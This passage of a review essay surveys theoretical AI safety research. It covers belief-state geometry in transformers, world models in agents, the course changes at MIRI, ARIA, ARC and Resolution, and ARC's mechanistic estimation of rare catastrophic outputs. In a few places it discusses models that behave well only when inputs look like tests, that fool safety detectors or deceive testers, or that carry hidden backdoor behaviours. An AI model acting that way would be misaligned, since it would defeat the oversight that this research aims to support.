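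Mess3 has a weakness as a test because the belief can be worked out from the forecast of the next symbol. The researchers therefore tried a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. Distances between points in the network matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The information about beliefs was spread over several layers, and the last layer did not contain all of it.

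Tests also revealed a structure that no one had expected from the theory of ideal prediction. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a different fractal partway through networks trained on Mess3 and attributes it to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier symbols. Attention builds up the belief by adding a contribution from each earlier symbol, with less weight on distant ones. Theorists could now extend the theory to explain how a real network approximates ideal prediction.

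These first networks were tiny, and their sources had only three to five hidden states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six open-source language models that had already finished their ordinary training. The researchers prompted the models with 20,000 symbols at a time from 40 sources, 30 of them newly designed. At the best layer, a linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers altered the activations to match a different belief, the models' forecasts moved towards what that belief implied. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

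The R² values probably overstate the support for the theory a little, since sequences with almost no structure also gave surprisingly high values for most types of source. The researchers had selected sources with low randomness and distinctive patterns. The smallest model predicted no better on ten of the 40 sources than a rule based only on the previous symbol. Changing a belief also changes the forecast it contains, so the effects of altering the activations may have come from the forecast alone. Even so, a theory developed independently of neural networks yielded a precise and surprising prediction about them that mostly held up.

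### A theorem about agents with goals

A network can predict well without having goals, so belief states leave out much of what agent foundations is about. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses goals directly. Its theorem applies to an agent in a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent's goals can be chains of up to n steps, and it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can query such an agent can estimate the true probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

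The method is to offer the agent two goals that it can't pursue together. A competent agent usually goes for the likelier one, so an observer can estimate the probabilities from enough of these choices. For example, if an agent handles chains of 101 steps at least 90% as well as the best possible agent, the estimate for an event with a probability of one half is off by at most 0.075. The result does not hold for agents that care only about their next step, because they can act perfectly without their choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

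Richens and colleagues then tried the method on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the world's rules with a low average error, which shrank with longer goals at about the rate in the formula. An experiment can't refute a correct proof, but this one showed that the conclusion can hold even when an assumption fails. This matters for agent foundations because real agents will rarely satisfy a theorem's assumptions exactly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their world or act partly at random. These theorems show that an agent's choices contain information about the world's rules, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

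### How much testing to ask for

It is fair to ask that a finished theory of agents be testable. But requiring immediate tests would have ruled out Landauer's limit in 1961, and requiring theorists to take their concepts from neural networks would have ruled out belief states. Physicists could wait fifty years to test Landauer's limit, however, because nothing dangerous depended on the answer. A company that relied on an untested theory of agents to decide whether an AI was safe would be taking a much bigger risk.

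A successful test on current models would not remove that risk, because the theory might still fail for a much more capable system, particularly one trying to deceive its testers. A failed test would be more informative, because a theory of all agents that is wrong about people or language models is either false or less general than it seemed.

Testing has also become faster. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has dramatically sped up the coding side of the work and can run simple empirical tests well. The theorist had found AI almost always useless for novel theory, but was still trying the newest models. If each test takes only days, theorists who spend years on a theory would lose little time by checking their partial results as they go.

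Some neural network theorists choose a target they can measure from the start, as the Alignment Research Center does when it compares its estimates with random sampling. Agent foundations researchers may not be able to do this while they are still looking for the right definitions. But they could say in advance what behaviour in people or language models would make them abandon a definition, and then look for it. That wouldn't require giving up their subject, so testability is a weaker reason than short timelines for moving to theory of current systems.

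## How research groups have changed course since 2024

Several organisations that do or fund theoretical safety research have changed course since 2024, mostly because AI was advancing faster than they had planned for. People call any such change a pivot, but the word covers at least four different things:

- Leaving theory for other work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this when it turned to policy and public communication.
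- Keeping the mathematics but changing its purpose. ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, did this with its Safeguarded AI programme.
- Keeping the aim but adding a target that researchers can measure, as ARC did.
- Merging groups and automating their research. Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how structure forms in networks during training, joined with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution.

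### MIRI leaves theory

MIRI had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. It focused on agent foundations from 2013, then switched in 2017 to more engineering-heavy alignment research. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, judged that this work had "largely failed". MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan.

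In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy aim is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Some staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected.

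In a poll in autumn 2023, the median forecast of MIRI's researchers put artificial general intelligence nine years away, which is not especially short by the standards of late 2026. So the leaders' pessimism probably had as much to do with how far the theory was from finished as with when AI would arrive. Soares and Yudkowsky even thought that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment.

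MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it under its legal umbrella as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

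MIRI doesn't seem to have closed the team for lack of money. According to MIRI (2024), the institute spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and more in 2025, as it hired people for communications and technical governance, which includes research on how to design effective AI regulation. The new direction has since attracted donors. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that the institute raised $3.4 million in its December appeal, followed by $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

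Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the January announcement, one staff member argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted to use its experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for safety standards. After the June announcement, a commenter said that a pause in AI development is useful only if someone uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not keep sponsoring research on problems it thinks need solving. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

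That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because even if smarter people eventually solve alignment, they would benefit from earlier work. But MIRI may have been the wrong place for that work. Another commenter drafted an open letter against the closure but abandoned it after talking to the team. The commenter now thought the theorists would be better off raising their own money and choosing their own direction than staying in an organisation that had no hope for their work.

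MIRI has changed course, but at least one employee still considers some of its old research a success. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, the employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021, which involved many more people, had produced essentially nothing.

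Some theorists continued to work on theory. In August 2024, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding, but mainly expected to continue with agent foundations, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. He invited monthly donations to support his work on when a self-modifying agent will preserve its safety-relevant properties. Other mathematical safety research was also growing. ALTER Israel (2024) reported that its American sister project, which supports safety research based on learning theory, had hired new researchers as MIRI moved away from mathematics.

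### ARIA changes what its mathematics is for

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that people could get economic value from powerful AI without releasing it directly. They would keep the AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems, such as one that helps balance an electricity grid, with mathematical guarantees that each was safe in its intended setting. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such "gatekeepers".

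The machine-learning part of the plan needed a new organisation. In June 2025, ARIA invited proposals through its *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for a single £18 million award, running from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The winner had to be a UK-based non-profit with world-class security and at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. Applicants had up to 40 pages to describe how they would organise and govern the new body. ARIA had already funded a handful of teams to develop full proposals.

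ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would probably appear soon without ARIA's help. When he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant, the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

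ARIA responded to fast AI progress by cancelling the work closest to machine learning, which AI companies were likely to do anyway, and putting the money into mathematical tools that the companies might not build. Critics of agent foundations might expect almost the opposite response. ARIA decided on the change while Dalrymple was director, and his successor, Nora Ammann, describes the new work in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026. The £18 million is going into an open-source toolkit that should let large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models, safety specifications and proofs. A small, trusted program checks the proofs, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote them.

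The toolkit still needs new theory. Software changes in discrete steps, physical machines change continuously, and both may face random events. ARIA is funding work on a common mathematical language for all of these, so that researchers can describe a whole system and prove things about it. The work is ambitious and does not start from the internal structure of today's language models, although ARIA expects such models to do much of the proving.

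ARIA mostly kept the same tools but changed their purpose. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, advances in frontier AI had also disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency dropped the next round of funding for applications such as energy grids and supply chains, but let existing projects finish and left its contracts for tools unchanged.

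One possible product is a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send messages over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires, and Dalrymple hopes that verified software could protect these connections. An American defence programme has already shown that verified components could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But writing the proofs took a lot of human work, which ARIA now hopes AI can do.

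Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) listing offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds such software, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that tries to break it. The new plan is easier to carry out before the programme ends in 2027, because software can be tested and improved quickly. It is also less ambitious about AI risk. A verified firewall could stop an AI from breaking into a water system, but the proof would not make the AI itself safer. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

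### ARC adds a measurable target

ARC has kept the same subject and aim. Christiano had favoured theory about neural networks since at least 2016, so ARC did not have to leave agent foundations to work on them. Since 2025, it has had a clearer test of success, which is whether it can predict a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of compute.

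Christiano was away from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when it adopted this target. He had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In ARC's announcement, he describes its work as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, for instance by training a network.

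With this target, ARC could learn quickly if the second bet has failed. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. This matters a lot when timelines are short, because researchers may still have time to try another approach. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers this an exceptional return for a project of ARC's size.

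But a measurable target can also be too easy. ARC might match sampling on small networks and still be unable to explain a leading language model. Christiano's most ambitious goals are methods that find explanations automatically, work on models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling cannot, such as how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Early success against sampling would therefore be encouraging, while a clear failure would be a strong reason to change the approach. ARC is also hiring someone to lead the automation of its research.

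### Timaeus and British government researchers form Resolution

Resolution goes much further with automation. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured post in mathematics and was head of research at Timaeus. Irving's colleagues from the institute's alignment team had run the £30 million Alignment Project. Timaeus had worked on applying singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn, to AI safety.

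Resolution's founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution argues in its launch announcement that small theory groups have not yet affected how companies train their largest models, and that doing so in the next two or three years will be extremely difficult. Separate groups that share ideas every six months will have only about six exchanges in three years. A larger organisation can put researchers in the same building and afford the security that AI companies may demand before they share unreleased models.

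Its founders also expect their research to be complementary. Timaeus's theory might show when during training a developer can best influence a model, but not what behaviour to aim for. The alignment team worked on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors), which might supply that guidance. But scalable oversight is also incomplete, because researchers don't yet know which habits a model is likely to pick up in training.

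In an interview recorded in June (Reed, 2026), Irving says he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20. He doubts that evidence from today's models will carry over to models smarter than people. To illustrate how generalisation can go wrong, he describes Sparrow, a model he worked on at Google DeepMind. Researchers had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After they also trained it on poetry, it still avoided racism in its answers but would write racist poems.

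Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because AI can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Resolution hopes that theory will also help people reject unpromising experiments before AI agents run thousands of them. It isn't confident that this will work in time. Current models can prove clearly stated theorems, but they are worse than the best human researchers at deciding which theorems are worth proving. If the theorists find only obstacles, Irving wants to publish those too, since they could justify slowing AI development.

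Resolution's launch plan was to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. It then received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and $52 million depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The guaranteed part would have funded MIRI for about fourteen years at its 2020 level of spending.

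Resolution predicts that researchers can apply some deep ideas from long-horizon agendas, including agent foundations, to existing language models, perhaps by combining them with scalable oversight. If so, theorists would have less need to choose between general theory and near-term results.

The announcement's closest thing to a worked example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Game theory can show that honest arguments are the best strategy for both sides, but this is little help unless learning theory can also show that ordinary training would find that strategy. The example makes the general idea plausible, but it uses game theory rather than the harder parts of agent foundations, such as logical uncertainty or trust between an agent and its successor.

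The work on belief states in transformers gives the claim some further support. But so far that theory has predicted what researchers find inside networks, and developers are still a long way from being able to use it to train safer ones. Resolution itself notes that no theory non-profit has yet changed frontier training, which is a reason for caution. Its claim is a reasonable bet, and the new grant should pay for a proper test.

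### Former MIRI theorists return to agent foundations

Resolution also hired people who did not intend to redirect their theory. Later in 2026, Gillen announced an agent foundations team there with Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. At least three of the five had worked at MIRI. They plan to continue research "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team", recruit more experienced researchers, and later take on interns and junior staff.

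Resolution can accommodate them because its research directors have a lot of freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire. The team does not promise to apply its ideas to language models, so that work may depend on interest from colleagues in other teams. Gillen says that joining is not an endorsement of everything Resolution does, and he expects disagreements about research priorities. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid automation research that could improve AI's general capabilities.

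People who claim that theorists are abandoning foundations are confusing institutions with individual researchers. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations, but Demski carried on without a salary, and two years later he and Garrabrant were based at an institution again. ARIA and ARC are poor examples of abandonment because neither had been doing agent foundations. These cases can't show how many theorists left the field, because people who quietly take a job at an AI company are less likely to publish an essay about it than people who are looking for funding or starting a team.

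The claim is more convincing as a description of where new money goes. Resolution lists five broad areas of interest, and agent foundations is one part of one of them. The other four concern trained networks or ways to train and supervise them. A five-person team would make up about 6 to 13% of an organisation with 40 to 80 staff, although the team hopes to grow. Agent foundations may therefore have more secure support than in late 2024 but still receive a small share of the money for theory.

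## Heuristic arguments: predicting a network's behaviour from its structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) predicts a network's average behaviour using heuristic arguments. These give deductive but fallible estimates, on the assumption that any structure left out of the argument doesn't matter. In 2026 ARC showed that such estimates can beat sampling on some networks with random weights. It can't yet do this for trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety.

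### The presumption of independence

Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a small circuit outputs 1 only if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. This requires all three bits to be 1, so the circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/8. If we knew of no connection between the two conditions, we would naturally guess that they are independent. Each holds with probability 1/4, so we would estimate 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

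The guess was too low because both conditions depend on x₂. We can correct it by adding the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(A, B) = 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

The circuit comes from *Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 progress report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The first guess followed what ARC calls the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument can change when someone points out structure that it left out.

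Mathematicians often reason this way informally. For example, they have long believed that every digit appears equally often in π, because they see no reason for any digit to be more common. Heuristic arguments, like the theory of logical uncertainty, concern what it is reasonable to believe about calculations nobody has carried out.

ARC also relies on the reverse idea, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that if a result would be an outrageous coincidence under the presumption of independence, there is a reason for it. If 7s made up a fifth of the first trillion digits of π, for example, mathematicians would look for an explanation. ARC adds that the explanation should not be much longer than the statement of the result, at least in the right formal language. ARC hopes this also holds for facts about neural networks, since a network is a mathematical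 object too.

### Mean and covariance propagation

ARC has mostly studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose the inputs to a layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying them by the weights W gives values z with means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, exactly. The mean of ReLU(z), however, depends on the whole distribution of z, so covariance propagation treats the z values as jointly normal. If z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the mean of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. Similar formulas cover nonzero means and give the new covariances. The method then repeats these steps for the next layer, again treating the z values as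 jointly normal, although this is no longer exactly true.

A tiny made-up network shows why covariances matter. The input x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The two hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Each hidden neuron has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The two neurons are never both above zero, so their covariance is negative, −0.16.

| What the estimate keeps track of | Variance it gives h₁ − h₂ | Estimated average output |
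|---|---|---|
| Means only | none | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The true average is 0.40. The last estimate is exact because h₁ − h₂ always equals x, which really is normal. In most networks some error remains, and it can build up over many layers.

ARC reduces the error by tracking cumulants, a family of statistics that starts with means (order 1) and variances and covariances (order 2). Cumulants of order 3 and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the true distribution departs from it. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes much more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or nearly 17 million, entries of order 3 and more than 4 billion of order 4.

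### Estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe

ARC wants these estimates mainly for failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a developer has a slow but careful detector C, perhaps a team of AI systems that investigates each output of a model M and returns 1 if it is catastrophic. The developer could search for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while training the model to make them less likely. Both steps require the average of C(M(x)), which is the probability of a catastrophe on an input x from that distribution. If the probability is one in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly contain no catastrophes for the training to correct.

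The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose someone analyses the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, then analyses the model and the inputs and finds that the conditions are independent. If each condition has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18). Estimating this by sampling alone would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure needs only about three million, a million for each condition, and fewer if they also understand the structure of the conditions.

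The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The failures of a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test might have a hidden common cause like this. ARC therefore needs explanations that include everything important, which are much harder to find than one reassuring fact about a model.

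The detector could also make mistakes, particularly if the model is capable enough to fool it. ARC's separate plan for this is to explain why outputs normally look safe, then flag any that look safe for a different reason.

### The matching sampling principle

Sampling works on any network that people can run, so it is a natural benchmark. ARC conjectures that a good explanation always allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling, using the same amount of compute. Its first attempt at stating this "matching sampling principle" is as follows:

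For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time needed to run the network once;
- its squared error is small enough, (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)], where the average and variance are over random inputs x;
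- G is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as running the network 10,000 times. Its squared error can be no larger than the expected squared error from averaging 10,000 samples.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce the average from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. Suppose a simple explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network is then run on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 each time. A statistician would conclude that the average is probably close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in its explanation connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator needs that explanation to get the right answer.

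ARC argues that deduction could always keep up with sampling because any difference large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. Take a circuit with 100 input bits and an average output of 0.49, where a simple argument predicts 0.50. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that different parts of the circuit share inputs, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, but the explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, which gives the estimator time to try all 1,024 combinations.

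With time for only 512 of them, the estimator would do slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that a method that does no worse than sampling on any network will do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

This first version has a loophole because the explanation can contain the answer. Someone could calculate the network's average output by brute force and use it as the explanation π, and the estimator would only have to copy it. This would satisfy the time and error bounds but explain nothing about the network.

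ARC's repair is to ask many questions instead of one. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x, and the estimator must predict the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone picks the context. The error bound becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

If the context is 100 bits long, there are 2^100 possible questions, far too many for π to list the answers. A short explanation has to contain something useful for most of them, and ARC expects that to be the network's structure. The bound applies only on average over contexts because ARC thinks accuracy on every context would be too strong a requirement. For example, a context could be a complicated computer program that the explanation contains nothing about.

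### Finding the explanation during training

Even the repaired principle is only a claim that an explanation exists, and developers would also need to find it. ARC's "train and explain" version therefore starts from a training algorithm T, which turns a random seed into weights. The claim is that every such T has an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimator must then match sampling on average over both seeds and contexts. The idea is that training builds up structure in small steps, so E could update the explanation at each step.

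If finding the explanation took as much computation as training, a developer would need twice as much computation in total. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. However, the principle allows any constant factor, so an explanation that took ten times as much computation to find as the weights would also satisfy it. A company racing its competitors might refuse to use that much.

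ARC doesn't require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. This is less worrying because the developer would run the explaining algorithm, E, and would not have to accept an explanation from the model. The guarantee would come from a proof that E works, but nobody has such a proof for realistic training.

### Rare outputs and random products

In 2024, in ARC's first large test of estimating rare events, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several ways of estimating how often a small language model would output a particular unlikely token, given inputs from a known distribution. Some methods extrapolated from the model's activations. Others used importance sampling, which samples more heavily from inputs that make the rare output likely and then corrects for that bias. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best. Hilton's talk *Low probability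 estimation* describes how the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights and developed the matching sampling principle.

ARC also tried problems with even less structure to learn. One was to estimate the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every one of k given directions, which is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. For two directions at right angles, the chance is 1/4, as predicted by the presumption of independence, but it rises to 1/3 if they are only 60 degrees apart.

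With many directions, the angles interact, and listing every interaction takes too long. ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time and, after each, replaces the result with the simple polynomial that best approximates it. It can then calculate the final polynomial's average exactly. The algorithm is competitive with sampling when the directions are random, but as of late 2025 ARC had no general solution for less uniform distributions.

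*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a May 2026 technical update from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats this as one case of a larger family of problems, in which the goal is to find the average of a product of random functions. The family includes estimating what share of assignments satisfy a random logical formula, and estimating the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. These results support the principle in cases where no explanation is needed because everything is random, but they don't test whether anyone can find an explanation for something a network has learned.

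### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result so far is about whole networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of MLPs with random weights over normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output, whereas most earlier theory about wide networks describes the average over all possible random weights.

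For a fixed number of layers, the researchers prove that their best algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because it runs the network about 1/ε² times and each run multiplies by n × n matrices. The algorithm's speed advantage therefore grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a target ε² of order 1/n² or smaller. It also treats depth as a constant, so it provides little evidence that the advantage holds for deep networks.

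Wu and colleagues then tested the method on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get an accurate answer for comparison. At a width of 256, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

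The method needed more than extra cumulants. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once tend to be much larger, so the researchers handle them more precisely. In some versions they also add a single number that summarises the next order of cumulants. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, and the method no longer performed as well as sampling.

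The experiment most relevant to safety concerned rare events. It used 205 random networks with four hidden layers, and replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. With as much compute as about 5,700 samples would take, the algorithm had a typical error of under 30% on events with a probability of around two in a million. That many samples would almost never include such an event, so sampling is useless at that level. The algorithm outperformed every alternative tested until the events were nearly another hundred times rarer.

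Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with sixteen. They adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Such "mechanistic training" might one day teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training data.

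These comparisons all count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling does, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. That seems fixable. The algorithms' trouble with depth is a bigger limitation, since much of what today's networks do depends on having many layers.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest from May to October 2026 to find better methods for deep networks. Entrants wrote programs that took the weights of a random MLP and estimated the average output of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, and as much AI help as they liked. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC admits that its own methods break down as depth grows, but it strongly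 expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

In the warm-up round, the networks had eight hidden layers, and the best entries seemed to be variants of ARC's third-order method combined with small learned networks. For Phase 1, ARC raised the depth to 32 layers, with 256 neurons in each. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

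*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, helps to explain why. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Methods that track only means and variances did about 40 times worse than plain sampling, because small errors in the means accumulate from layer to layer. The survey leaves out the entrants at the top of the leaderboard, who had not published their methods.

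Some entrants got good results by combining the two approaches. One sampled the network, compared the sampled averages at layer 6 with an estimate calculated from the weights, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This improved accuracy by a factor of 2.39 on networks the entrant had not used for tuning. A developer who only wants to know whether a model is safe would be satisfied with such a hybrid. ARC permits hybrids, but its larger plans depend on estimates that remain accurate when sampling finds nothing.

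For Phase 2 the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October, with winners due on 15 November. A win for mechanistic methods on these networks would be encouraging, but less so than a win on the 32-layer networks would have been.

Phase 1 is only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle, because the principle concerns the best possible algorithm, not what people can find in six weeks. It is stronger evidence that the work is hard. ARC chose random networks as an easier starting point, and its methods still fail on deep ones.

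### How far this is from frontier models

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Trained networks are harder to analyse than random ones because training coordinates particular weights. In a wide random network, the low-order cumulants capture most of the relevant information. Training may make a few specific high-order cumulants important too, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all. ARC hopes that the explanation can list the ones to track. Another idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the methods for random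 networks would apply to the remaining randomness.

ARC has made some progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. By late 2025 it had worked out what information the explanation should contain, but not how to calculate the answer from it fast enough in every case. Wu and colleagues also point out that another group used means and covariances in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, so training doesn't make the approach useless, at least for very small networks. Weights chosen to hide a behaviour, which ARC studies in its work on backdoors, are a further challenge.

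A frontier language model is much further away. The Phase 2 networks have 16.8 million parameters, and a model with a trillion would have about 60,000 times as many. Architecture may be a bigger problem than size, because language models are transformers rather than MLPs and reuse the same weights for every token they write. ARC expects even random networks that reuse their weights in a loop to be much harder to predict than MLPs, because they can contain far more interesting structure.

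The inputs are different too. Wu and colleagues used normally distributed noise, which has a simple formula, but nobody has a formula for the requests people send to a chatbot. A developer could use a second AI model to generate realistic requests from random noise. The question would then be purely mathematical, but ARC would have to explain the second model as well.

Christiano gives the example of randomly generated maths problems. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

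### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

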